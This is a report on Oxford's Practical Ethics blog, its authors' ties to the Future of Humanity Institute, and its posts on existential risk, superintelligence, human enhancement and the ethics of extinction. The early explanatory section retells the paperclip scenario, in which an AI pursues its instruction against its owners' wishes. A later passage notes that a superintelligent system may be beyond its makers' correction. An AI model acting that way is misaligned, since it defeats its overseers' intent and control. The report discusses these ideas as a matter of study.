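# Oxford's Practical Ethics blog on superintelligence and AI risk, 2010–2025

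## The blog, its authors and its ties to the Future of Humanity Institute

Practical Ethics is a group blog on which philosophers at the University of Oxford have commented on the ethics of current events since November 2007. It belongs to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, which was called the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics until October 2024. Most of its posts concern medicine and everyday morality, but some of its authors have also written about human extinction, artificial intelligence (AI) and the use of technology to improve human beings. Two of them, Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024.

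Researchers and staff of centres in the Philosophy Faculty write the blog, with an occasional invited guest, according to the University of Oxford's *Practical Ethics Blog* page. Their task is to analyse current events and academic research in an accessible way and to start a debate. Under the blog's disclaimer, the arguments are "entirely the authors' own", so a post on machine intelligence by an FHI researcher does not commit FHI or the Uehiro Centre to its conclusion. Anyone may comment, with or without a background in ethics, but comments must be polite, concise and relevant. The blog's staff delete abuse, defamation and spam, and the policy bans racism, sexism, homophobia and other hate speech. Authors reply where they can, though not always under old posts.

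The Uehiro Centre's administrator sent out the launch notice, *new ethics blog announced* (Wood, 2007), promising comment at least daily for a trial month, with a focus on science and technology. The notice did not mention AI, and the first posts were about a "supermouse", monkey cloning, brain imaging, obesity and home medical diagnosis.

The blog's content has since become quite mixed. The index of recent posts on Practical Ethics includes staff essays, reports of lectures, and cross-posts first published elsewhere, such as on the blog of the American Philosophical Association or the forum of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. A consultant psychologist studying for Oxford's master's degree in practical ethics contributed a piece on mental health chatbots. Every year the blog also publishes the best entries to a student essay prize, now open to anyone enrolled at a British university, with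 a limit of 2,000 words. Practical Ethics' *Announcement* of the 2017 winners, the third set, followed what it called an "enforced time offline". Because an undergraduate's finalist essay and a professor's comment appear in the same format, readers can infer little about a post's authority from the blog's name alone.

### Some ideas behind the posts

The posts on AI and extinction assume that readers know some terms. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend or ought to want. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) retells Bostrom's best-known illustration of the problem, in which a powerful system is given the job of raising a paperclip factory's output. If the system can improve itself to pursue that goal, it eventually turns first the Earth and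 then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The disaster happens because the system, without malice, follows its instruction literally, and the instruction doesn't match what the factory's owner wanted.

Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history of FHI, describes existential risk as the ways in which humanity could go prematurely extinct or lose its long-term potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow would therefore count, even if everyone survived it. Human enhancement is the use of drugs, genetics or devices to raise human abilities above the normal level. For example, a stimulant is treatment for a patient with an attention disorder but enhancement for a healthy student who takes it before an exam.

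Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher who died in 2017, gave an argument that explains why some philosophers treat extinction as different in kind from other catastrophes. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the 99 per cent war and extinction is very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, though he thought most people would say the second difference is greater.

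Counting deaths alone suggests the opposite. In a world of eight billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills only 80 million more. Parfit's reason was the future that extinction would prevent. The survivors of the first war could rebuild, the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and the few thousand years of civilisation so far could be a tiny fraction of its whole history. Parfit did not think one had to be a utilitarian, who would count the lost happiness, to accept this. For someone who cares mainly about science, the arts and moral progress, extinction would destroy nearly all of what these might have become. The main question is whether it is bad that people who could have lived never do. Someone who thinks an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists at some time will find the second step much smaller.

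### Two institutes in one faculty

Parfit had both intellectual and domestic ties to FHI. Ough writes that when Sandberg took up his post there in January 2006, he lodged in Parfit's house, as did Bostrom, who had the master bedroom and collected the rent.

The Uehiro Centre was the older of the two bodies. The Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese non-profit founded in 1987, supported the centre from 2003. Julian Savulescu directed the centre in the blog's early years. He held the university's Uehiro Chair in Practical Ethics and wrote on medical ethics and human enhancement.

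FHI followed in 2005 as a three-year project. Its first funding came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million that year. Savulescu helped FHI get this funding by telling Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research on the future, according to Ough, who adds that the details are hazy after two decades. Martin's school at Oxford supplied £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In those years, according to Sandberg, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director and took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Its funding grew after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, granted £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and FHI expanded to about 40 staff.

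Both bodies sat in the Faculty of Philosophy. An FHI job advertisement on Practical Ethics, which gave pay rates as of October 2008, described FHI as part of the James Martin 21st Century School and hosted by the faculty.

A third body in the same faculty, the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences (abbreviated BEP in its newsletter), dealt with stem cells, cloning and genetics. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, an online chronology, assigns the program to FHI and says that the program managed the blog with the Uehiro Centre, which would make FHI a co-owner. The program's own newsletter contradicts this. BEP (2006) lists Savulescu as director and calls FHI a "fellow James Martin Project at the Philosophy Faculty". Savulescu thus headed two of the three bodies from which the blog recruited its authors in 2007, and Bostrom headed the third.

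### The links between them

Contact between the biosciences program (BEP) and FHI began well before the blog. By mid-2006 they shared a weekly graduate seminar, then in its third term, on topics relevant to both. Discussions there helped shape *Human Enhancement* (2009), which Savulescu and Bostrom were editing. Savulescu lectured on method in applied ethics at an FHI workshop in March 2006, and BEP announced a joint launch conference for that October. The *Timeline* records a joint workshop in the same month.

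FHI's first major project was also a joint one. FHI and the Uehiro Centre together formed the Oxford branch of ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008, and their part was cognitive enhancement. Sandberg recalls that FHI "incubated inside and alongside the Centre" and that the two shared offices in Littlegate House, on St Ebbe's Street, for the first years. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, but the launch notice, a document from the Centre's side, supports him on this point, because Wood sent it from Suite 8, Littlegate House. By Sandberg's account, the two stayed close until FHI moved to another building in 2021.

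An early, undated list of 26 contributors on the blog is the best record of who wrote for Practical Ethics. It places Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Rebecca Roache at FHI. Toby Ord, later known for a book on existential risk, is the clearest case of a joint appointment, as a research associate of both FHI and the Uehiro Centre. The list describes Nicholas Shackel, who had joined FHI as a research fellow in December 2006 according to the *Timeline*, as a lecturer at Cardiff and a fellow of the Uehiro Centre. Most of the others belonged to the Uehiro Centre or the biosciences program.

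Sandberg is the most important FHI author for this report. He had a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Stockholm and an interest in transhumanism, the movement for improving human bodies and minds with technology, and he stayed at FHI from January 2006 until it closed. FHI largely wound down its work on enhancement around 2010, but Sandberg continued his with colleagues at the Uehiro Centre. He and Savulescu published a paper in 2008 on drugs that might strengthen love and marriage, and several more followed between 2013 and 2015, with the Uehiro researcher Brian Earp as lead author. In 2016 Sandberg, Bostrom and Thomas Douglas published a paper on the "unilateralist's curse", a problem about risky actions that any one member of a group can take alone. Douglas appears in the early author list as a doctoral student at the Uehiro Centre.

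In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired Armstrong as a technical researcher on AI safety while Bostrom was working on the book, in September 2011 according to the *Timeline*. It had already published a technical report by Armstrong in 2010, on how to make an AI system indifferent to certain facts about the world. He then wrote a paper with Sandberg and Bostrom on "oracle" AI, a system confined to answering questions. Armstrong's name is missing from the early list of blog authors, most likely because the list predates his appointment. He and Sandberg both wrote for the blog on AI and related risks in the years up to 2016.

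There is less evidence for the best-known joint event. On 1 July 2010 the Uehiro Centre held a conference on the ethics of emerging technologies, with existential risks on the programme. *Existential Risks* (2015), a one-line entry on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) website, lists the session but names no speaker. Someone from FHI probably gave the talk, since the institute listed it.

People who shared offices and a weekly seminar very likely tried out their arguments on one another before posting them. But Practical Ethics was the Uehiro Centre's publication, and FHI's people wrote for it as contributors. Sandberg mentions it among the outlets for which FHI's members wrote, next to *The Conversation*, *BBC Future* and *New Scientist*. He counts a different blog, Overcoming Bias, as FHI's own outreach. That blog, a forum on rationality and the future, started in November 2006, so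 FHI already had a place to publish when Practical Ethics began a year later. Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache, Shackel and Savulescu's deputy Guy Kahane appear on the early author lists of both blogs.

### The end of FHI and the new Uehiro institute

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. The student newspaper Cherwell reported that Bostrom spoke of a "pressure to conform". Sandberg wrote that bureaucracy suffocated FHI and that, for example, it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

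Sandberg also concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics, made serious missteps in its messages to other parts of Oxford, and kept its informal structure after outgrowing it. Others who knew FHI agree that it had failings. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. According to Ough, his resignation letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Häggström (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, openly speculates that the usual academic measures and rituals seem superfluous to someone who thinks that cutting the chance of doom by one in a million is obviously urgent, and that ignoring them for years wears out the hosts' patience.

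The university has explained very little. Its statement, which Ough prints, says that it regularly considers how best to structure its research, that it decided to close FHI after such consideration, and that FHI had made an important contribution to an emerging field. Ough sent detailed questions and received the same text in reply. The *Timeline* links the closure to a controversy in January 2023, when Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996. That cannot explain the freeze, which came more than two years earlier. It may have influenced the decision about contracts later in 2023, but neither the university's statement nor FHI's mentions it.

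The Uehiro Centre fared better, becoming the Uehiro Oxford Institute on 1 October 2024 with a new gift from its Japanese foundation. Its founding director was Roger Crisp, a moral philosopher already on the blog's early author list. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* (2024) places the institute in the Humanities Division, with strong links to the Faculty of Philosophy. According to Cherwell's *New Oxford ethics institute aims to answer ‘how should we live?’* (2024), the move out of the faculty reflected the need for several disciplines to work together on ethical questions. FHI had also wanted more independence from the faculty and had asked Open Philanthropy to make its case to the vice-chancellor, a request that, by FHI's own account, was badly received.

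The blog stayed with the Uehiro side. It began on the commercial host Typepad and then ran for many years at blog.practicalethics.ox.ac.uk, where *Launch of the Uehiro Oxford Institute* announced the change. Its archive, including the posts by FHI's researchers, is now at blog.uehiro.ox.ac.uk.

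## 2010 to 2016: existential risk, AI and human enhancement

In November 2012 newspapers reported that a "Terminator centre" would open at the University of Cambridge, and illustrated the story with red-eyed robot heads. Cambridge academics had planned a research project on threats to human survival, including autonomous machines. Practical Ethics' *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* responded to the coverage with a general argument for investigating strange risks. Its author, most likely Sandberg, asked whether researchers should spend time and grant money on a danger that some people consider significant and others minuscule.

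The argument starts by supposing that a large asteroid might hit the Earth and that experts give very different estimates of the chance. Most people would want astronomers to investigate, even if the risk is probably low, because everyone would then know whether to stop worrying or to act. Most people also think they understand nuclear war and climate change well enough for researchers to go straight to solutions. But they would refuse to fund a study of the risk from summoning demons. Many people put machine intelligence in the same class as demons before checking what any expert thinks.

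The author's explanation is the "silliness heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people judge from surface features that a message is too silly to consider. A claim can seem silly because it looks absurd or improbable, because nothing practical depends on it, because believing it would make the listener look foolish, or because it is politically unacceptable. Only the first reason bears on whether the claim is true, and even then people usually match the claim to a familiar pattern without weighing evidence. A serious claim also seems silly when it resembles a silly one. When a reader asked how this differed from the familiar "absurdity heuristic", the reply was that absurdity covers mainly the first reason.

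People use the shortcut because it filters out a lot of nonsense with little effort. It works where experience has trained their intuitions but misleads them about things that have never happened. The author therefore thinks it overconfident to reject future technological risks out of hand. News coverage makes the problem worse. Journalists illustrate automation gone wrong with the Terminator because everyone recognises it, and other journalists copy them. The public, including future journalists, then learns from these pictures what the research is supposedly about.

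The author recommends that researchers build up slowly from one sensible claim to the next, though this may take a lifetime. A bland title such as "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" would avoid mockery but would also fail to interest potential funders. Everyone else, the author argues, should put more effort into checking a claim the more likely it is to be true, the more important it would be if true, and the more future effort the check could save. Existential risks are so important that they deserve some effort even when they seem very unlikely.

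### When ridicule is a fair filter

Nobody can investigate every strange claim, and people who laugh at most of them lose very little. The author accepts this for claims about demons, but it is hard to reach the same conclusion with a rule that weighs a claim's probability against its stakes. Large enough stakes outweigh almost any low probability, so under this rule a demonologist's prediction of the end of the world might also merit research funding.

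A reply in the comments, apparently by the author, discusses how small a risk must be before it can be ignored. One possible threshold is 1 in 7 billion a year, because in a world of 7 billion people any smaller risk means less than one expected death a year, even if the event would kill everyone. But this counts only people now alive. If extinction also prevented a million times as many future lives, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 7 quadrillion, and the commenter concedes that utilitarian arguments like Bostrom's may lower it to absurdly small numbers.

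The same reply gives a reason to think that checking is practical. An argument that is 99.9 per cent certain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that three independent arguments of that quality are all wrong is 1 in a billion, and for four it is 1 in a trillion, so four are enough to rule out a risk of 1 in 7 billion. Six are enough for a risk of 1 in 7 quadrillion. Independence is hard to achieve, since arguments about a technology that nobody has built tend to share assumptions.

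A better reason to separate AI from demons is that people who have looked into AI still disagree about it. Some of them dismiss the danger without ridiculing it. Agar (2016), in *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom, accepts that AI raises problems nobody can yet solve. But he distinguishes problems that people can rationally expect to solve from those they cannot, and puts unfriendly superintelligence in the first group. This is an argument against delaying AI, but it gives no reason to ridicule the research, because expecting a solution is only reasonable if somebody is working on one.

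Films are not evidence for or against the risk from advanced AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reports in his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that more than half the time, people first respond to the subject of advanced AI by comparing it with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. The worry predates both films. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and *The Terminator*, the earlier of the two, came out in 1984.

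The films may also have had the opposite effect to the one the post describes, by drawing attention to AI risk. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, class superintelligence as a "charismatic" threat. If people can worry about only so many things at once, a vivid danger may crowd out a duller one that is more likely. The Cambridge headlines fit both accounts, because the robots made the project look foolish but also got it into the newspapers. The silliness heuristic explains why some people dismissed AI risk in 2012, but we can't tell from it whether the subject received too little attention overall.

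### Asteroids, bird flu, Petrov and Mars

Other posts apply similar reasoning to dangers that few people find silly. Sandberg wrote the one on Mars and probably the other three.

On 15 February 2013 the asteroid 2012 DA14 passed closer to the Earth than some satellites. On the same day an unrelated object broke up over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of hundreds of kilotons of explosive, and the sonic boom shattered glass, injuring people. People were petitioning the White House for a planetary defence, and *Live from the shooting gallery*, published on Practical Ethics that day, asked how much defence would be rational and ethical.

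Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that an impact big enough to kill everyone happens once in a hundred million years, and that a government will pay $5 million to prevent one road death. With 7 billion people alive, such impacts would cause an average of 70 deaths a year, so the government should pay up to $350 million a year to remove the risk entirely, or $175 million to halve it. Including smaller impacts that could destroy a city would raise the figure. This calculation gives no value to people who would have lived later. Counting them, as Parfit's comparison does, would raise it far more, so the result depends more on that moral choice than on the astronomy.

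*Ferretting out fearsome flu*, from about December 2011, discusses a case where more knowledge may not help, although it nearly always does with asteroids. Scientists had made a strain of bird flu that could most likely spread between humans and start a pandemic if it escaped. The work was "dual use" because the same result could help doctors prepare for a natural pandemic or help someone cause one. The advice to investigate a risk before dismissing it is harder to apply here, since the investigation creates some of the danger.

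Simon Beard, who had moved from FHI to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in a guest post in April 2016 that scientists are not always the best judges of the risks of their own research. Everyone bears the risk of an accident, but the scientists get the discovery. Beard wrote about the subject again on Practical Ethics in 2018, after the United States lifted its moratorium on such experiments and issued new guidelines for them.

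*Petrov Day* marks the night of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was monitoring early-warning satellites from a bunker near Moscow. Soviet strategy was to counter-attack immediately on warning of approaching missiles. Relations with the United States were very tense because Soviet jets had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing everyone on board. Shortly after midnight the computers reported a missile heading for Russia. Petrov correctly judged that this was a false alarm.

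According to the post, written on the 31st anniversary in 2014, "the human species nearly came to an end" that night. That is probably too strong, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to order a launch, and even a full nuclear war might have left some survivors. On Parfit's view, the difference between some survivors and none matters a great deal. But near misses are among the few kinds of evidence about disasters that have never happened, and in 2014 there was no comparable record of near misses for AI.

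In *The goodness of being multi-planetary* (October 2016), Sandberg disputed an editorial in *The Economist*. Elon Musk wanted to settle Mars to make human extinction less likely, and the magazine had objected that making the Earth expendable is a bad reason to settle other planets. The objection is weak, because insuring a house doesn't mean treating it as expendable.

The benefit of a second planet depends on whether the same disaster could hit both. If each planet had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its people in a given century, and the two risks were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1 in a million. An asteroid impact fits this model well, provided the settlement can survive without supplies from Earth, so a settlement on Mars would be good protection against some of the dangers discussed on the blog. It would be poor protection against a hostile superintelligence, because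 a system able to take over the Earth could probably also reach Mars.

### Why every moral theory might agree

All these posts assume that preventing extinction is important. *Moral Agreement on Saving the World* (2015), most likely by the philosopher Theron Pummer, claims that people can accept this whatever moral theory they hold. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists believe in duties and rights, and virtue ethicists start from good character, but all three should agree that it is very important to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would eliminate all intelligent beings on the planet. The post leaves open how to reduce that risk.

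The claim is plausible because the catastrophe would also kill the billions of people now alive, so even someone who gives no weight to future people has reason to prevent it. A deontologist can appeal to a duty to protect people from being killed, and a virtue ethicist can say that a benevolent person would try to prevent the deaths. The agreement is not complete, since Roger Crisp later doubted on the same blog that extinction would be bad at all.

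Even so, the agreement settles less than it seems to. People who all call extinction risk very important may disagree about whether to spend a thousandth or a tenth of national income on reducing it, and the answer depends mostly on the value of future lives. They may also disagree about means, since a deontologist could refuse to violate rights even to reduce the risk. The wording also fits AI badly, because intelligent beings would still exist on the planet if machines replaced humanity. To count this as the same kind of catastrophe, one has to add that human beings matter in particular, or that the machines' existence would have no value, and moral theories differ on these points.

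Other people reject morality altogether. In one of his first posts, Armstrong recalled hearing that morality is only a social convention, so torture isn't wrong, a sobering claim for someone trying to get people to care about existential risk. He replied that people who think "anything goes" without objective morality have become subjectivists about their values but not about their meta-ethics, their view of what values are. They still assume that only an objective value could give them a reason to act. Once they drop that assumption too, they can still oppose torture or extinction simply because they care about preventing it.

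### Armstrong and the thinking machines

Armstrong worked on AI safety at FHI but seldom wrote about it on the blog. Of his first four posts and his last ten, one discusses AI and none discusses superintelligence. *Stuart Armstrong's Posts* covers politicians' pay, surveillance, parenting and innovation. In one of the last ten posts, he notes that more than half of the world's food is lost or thrown away, and argues that this waste might one day save humanity from extinction. Efficient businesses keep minimal reserves, which leaves nothing to fall back on in a disaster. If people really waste half the food, a catastrophe could in principle halve production and still leave as much as they now eat.

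The exception is *World funds: implement free mitigations*, from late 2011. Armstrong observes that most stories about the far future are warnings or morality tales, and that it is better to take a specific model and work out its consequences. In his model, governments strictly respect property rights, and either AI or "uploads" (AIs modelled on real human brains) become possible. The economy would grow enormously, but human workers would become obsolete. Some investors would become unbelievably rich and everyone else would be destitute.

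Armstrong argues that people could guard against this now for free. The title suggests investment funds held for humanity as a whole. If such a fund owned a thousandth of the world's capital, and the total then grew a thousandfold, the fund would be worth as much as all capital today. People who think the scenario is very unlikely lose almost nothing by agreeing, which gets around the silliness heuristic. But the plan relies on owners keeping their property, so it offers no protection against a superintelligence that ignores property rights, the danger that most concerned FHI.

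Other writers on the blog were more interested in machines with limited tasks. Between mid-2015 and the end of 2016, only one post had "superintelligence" in its title, and it was about human enhancement. *The Tunnel Problem* (July 2015) asked how to program a driverless car to respond when a child blocks the entrance to a tunnel. Two posts in autumn 2015 discussed killer robots, one prompted by South Korean gun turrets that can identify, track and attack targets. In February 2016 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong proposed a computer system and phone app that would study people's moral judgements and help to improve them. He also considered whether it would make users morally lazy. That month, a student essay asked whether to take moral advice from computers, and a guest post asked whether humanity wants computers to make moral decisions at all.

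Like work on AI alignment, these posts concern whose values a machine should follow. Engineers can recall a badly programmed car, and a user can ignore bad advice from an app, but it may be impossible to correct a system that is far more intelligent than its makers. Sandberg (2015) made a more general case for safety outside the blog, in *Artificial intelligence*, published by the Oxford Martin School. He explained why he had signed an open letter for socially beneficial AI. He wrote that it might seem odd to ask for something everyone wants, but that the field had traditionally concentrated on building AI.

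In the guest post *Enhancing Wisdom* (September 2015), the Brazilian philosopher Darlei Dall'Agnol linked AI risk to human enhancement. The physicist Stephen Hawking had declared that philosophy is dead and that AI could end the human race. Dall'Agnol replied that AI would end the human race only if philosophy were dead. On this view, the danger comes from power without wisdom, and one remedy is to improve people.

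### Human enhancement, up to 2022

The simplest enhancement discussed on the blog is taking a cognition-enhancing drug. According to *Two Types of Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement* (2018), Sandberg suggested that students might learn more overall if they could take such drugs under medical supervision, and that this would be preferable to bans that drive them to illicit use. The suggestion partly answers the complaint that taking these drugs is cheating. Students can rise in the rankings of a competitive exam only if others fall, so a drug that everyone takes gives no one an advantage. But a student who learns more chemistry benefits whatever the others do.

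The case for enhancement drugs depends on whether they work. A 2015 review of 24 studies of modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, found some benefits for healthy people and prompted two guest posts. The psychologist Nadira Faber argued in 2016 that "smart drugs" can also make people less clever. If the drugs do work, it is hard to say why a pill should be worse in principle than coffee or a good teacher. In a seminar that Practical Ethics reported on in March 2016, the philosopher Neil Levy defended a "parity principle", which rejects any difference in principle between enhancement and traditional ways of improving people.

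Genetic enhancement raises a further problem when parents choose it for their children. Armstrong imagined a "genetic supermarket" of safe and effective interventions for health, strength, happiness or morality, and asked whether parents should be allowed to buy them. He gave three reasons for letting people make their own choices: they have a right to do what they want with themselves, they know their own preferences best, and they learn from the results. These reasons don't justify parental choice, because parents are choosing for a child whose preferences don't exist yet, and they rarely have enough children to learn from experience. But a government official would know no more about the child and wouldn't have to live with the result.

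Moral enhancement, the improvement of people's motives or conduct, links human enhancement to existential risk. Savulescu and the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson developed the main argument in a 2008 paper and in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argued that people care most about those close to them and about the near future because human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. With modern technology, a small group can kill millions of people, and large populations can collectively damage the climate. Cognitive enhancement would increase the danger by enabling more people to do great harm. Persson and Savulescu concluded that people's motives urgently need improving, by biological means if safe ones can be found. An interview with Savulescu, cross-posted on the blog in 2017, raised the question of whether humans are "genetically unfit" to deal with climate change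 and growing inequality.

They also argued that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. If, for illustration, one person in a million would release a deadly virus given the chance, there would be 7,000 such people in a population of 7 billion. A voluntary programme would probably miss nearly all of them. A compulsory one that worked on 99 per cent would still leave 70, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Compulsion is therefore necessary for the argument but may not be sufficient. It would also require a government with power over everyone's motives, run by people who had not yet been enhanced. Such a government could become a permanent tyranny, which also counts as an existential risk.

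Joao Fabiano questioned what would count as an improvement. In *Less cooperation, please* (2015), he criticised the habit of treating any increase in cooperation or altruism as a moral gain. An army at war is highly cooperative, for example, and more loyalty within each of two armies can make both more dangerous. In 2017 he wrote that moral philosophers prefer cases where one person makes a single decision with clear short-term results, whereas the effects of moral enhancement would depend on how millions of enhanced people treated each other over time.

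Stronger moral motives could even increase the risk. Hazem Zohny's 2018 post on "utilitarian supervillains" discusses Thanos, an Avengers film villain who tries to kill half of all life in the universe because he sincerely wants to reduce suffering. A drug that made him care more about suffering would not help. Moral enhancement would have to improve people's judgement as well as their feelings, and it is much less clear how a drug could improve judgement.

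The most ambitious enhancement proposals would raise human abilities far above current levels. *Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence* (July 2015) considers the objections that an enhanced person has cheated by avoiding effort or is no longer the same person. The second objection is more serious for radical enhancement. A slightly better memory leaves someone's plans and character intact, but suddenly becoming superintelligent might leave so little of them that the person who wanted the change would no longer exist to enjoy it.

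In 2022 David Lyreskog argued on the blog that radical enhancement is not rational. Agar had defended limits on enhancement in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), arguing that people value abilities partly by human standards, so abilities far beyond the human range may be worth less to them. To the objection that much greater intelligence would still be useful, for instance to cure diseases, Agar answered that people can get most of these benefits from external tools without changing themselves. However, this answer depends more on keeping those tools under control as they become more powerful.

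## 2017 to November 2022: extinction, work and the moral status of machines

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about extinction and to count the deaths of the first 99 per cent of humanity as a greater loss than the deaths of the last 1 per cent. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) was the first paper to test this prediction. Stefan Schubert summarised the results that October in a Practical Ethics post of the same title and named advanced AI as one of the technologies that could cause human extinction.

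The researchers first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. They then gave new participants three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They replaced Parfit's 99 per cent with 80 to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. Those who did then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead, or between 80 per cent dead and everyone dead. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second difference.

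The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Participants saw one of up to five versions of the question. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
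|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about how people would answer the standard version of the question. Schubert and colleagues explain that answers to the other versions differed because people were thinking about different things. When people imagine billions of deaths, they focus on the victims, and by that measure killing 80 per cent is almost as bad as killing everyone. They have less immediate harm to think about when the question involves zebras or sterility, though the effect of sterility was not statistically significant in the American sample. Briefly reminding people that humanity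 could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction also changed many answers.

The authors suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought more carefully. In both general samples, people who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the last row of the table is weak evidence for this, because the future in that version had no war, crime or sadness, so extinction would mean losing far more. The Americans in the first survey expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and on average they were close to neutral on whether an extra happy person makes the world better. People with those views could give the standard answer even after taking the future into account.

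*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) also found that wording matters. Asked about extinction alone, 63 per cent of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median estimate of the risk this century was 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China. But in the same survey, the median American wanted a risk of 30 per cent before making it the top priority, and the median Chinese participant 40 per cent. A short course on multiplying probabilities by stakes did not make Americans rank extinction any higher.

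### Crisp's case for doubting that extinction is bad

More than a fifth of the Americans in the 2019 survey did not call extinction bad. Roger Crisp published an argument that might support their answer in the *New Statesman* on 10 August 2021, and cross-posted it as *Would Extinction be so Bad?* on Practical Ethics. *Moral Agreement on Saving the World* had claimed in 2015 that every moral theory would support preventing such a catastrophe.

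Crisp imagines a huge asteroid that will end all life on Earth unless someone deflects it. The choice is hard because survival would not be good for every sentient being. Some people are dying in agony that no drug can control, and the future will contain an enormous amount of suffering, much of it in animals, which vastly outnumber humans. To compare this suffering with the good in the future, Crisp borrows a test from the Harvard philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which one judges an outcome by imagining living through every experience in it. Crisp would not accept an offer to live through all the pains and pleasures still to come.

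Another person might accept, so Crisp adds a more precise argument. Most ways of comparing outcomes assume that enough pleasure can make up for any pain. Crisp suggests that some pains, such as an hour of torture by electric shock, may be so terrible that no amount of good can outweigh them. People who have never suffered such pain may underestimate it. Torture victims often say they cannot convey it, and the writer Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour, found that she could not remember her own pain once it had stopped. If nothing can outweigh one hour of torture, and the future will contain many such hours, immediate extinction would be the best outcome. Crisp concludes only that this might be true, and that the value of extinction deserves much more study.

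In the Mises Institute's *Anti-life Ethics*, a columnist called this one of the strangest arguments they had ever read. This is the kind of reaction the "silliness heuristic" describes, and it doesn't identify a mistake. A better reply is that the claim about torture proves too much. Suppose everyone on Earth will have a long and happy life, but one person will first suffer an hour of torture and then recover. If no good can outweigh that hour, it would be better for the asteroid to kill them all, even if the victim would rather live.

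It is also hard to say where the unlimited badness begins. Ten hours of slightly milder pain seem worse than one hour of torture, and a hundred hours of still milder pain seem worse than that. After enough steps, the pain is a faint headache lasting an extremely long time. If each step makes things worse, the headache is worse than the torture, and no kind of pain is special. Crisp would have to say that at some point a tiny drop in intensity matters more than any increase in duration. One can accept this, perhaps by saying that the boundary is vague, but it makes the argument much less attractive.

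The problem remains even if there are other reasons to prevent extinction. EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* lists five that Toby Ord has discussed, concerning the future, the present, the past, humanity's virtues and its cosmic significance. If no good can outweigh an hour of torture, none of these can either, so anyone who defends preventing extinction on these grounds has to reject that claim. Even then, it is uncertain whether the future will contain more good than suffering, and the number of animals makes that a serious question.

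### The unilateralist's curse

Crisp's argument is about what would be best, but people who acted on such arguments on their own would create a further danger. If many people could each release a deadly virus, it would be released if just one of them wrongly believed that extinction was for the best. This is an extreme case of the unilateralist's curse, which Sandberg, Bostrom and Thomas Douglas described in a 2016 paper. Sandberg (March 2020) applied it to Covid-19 in *Pandemic Ethics*.

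The curse arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Sandberg's examples include publishing a security flaw in common software, releasing a genetically modified organism and geoengineering the climate. He assumes everyone means well and acts only if their own evidence suggests the action would do good. Even so, the more people who decide separately, the more likely one of them is to make a mistake.

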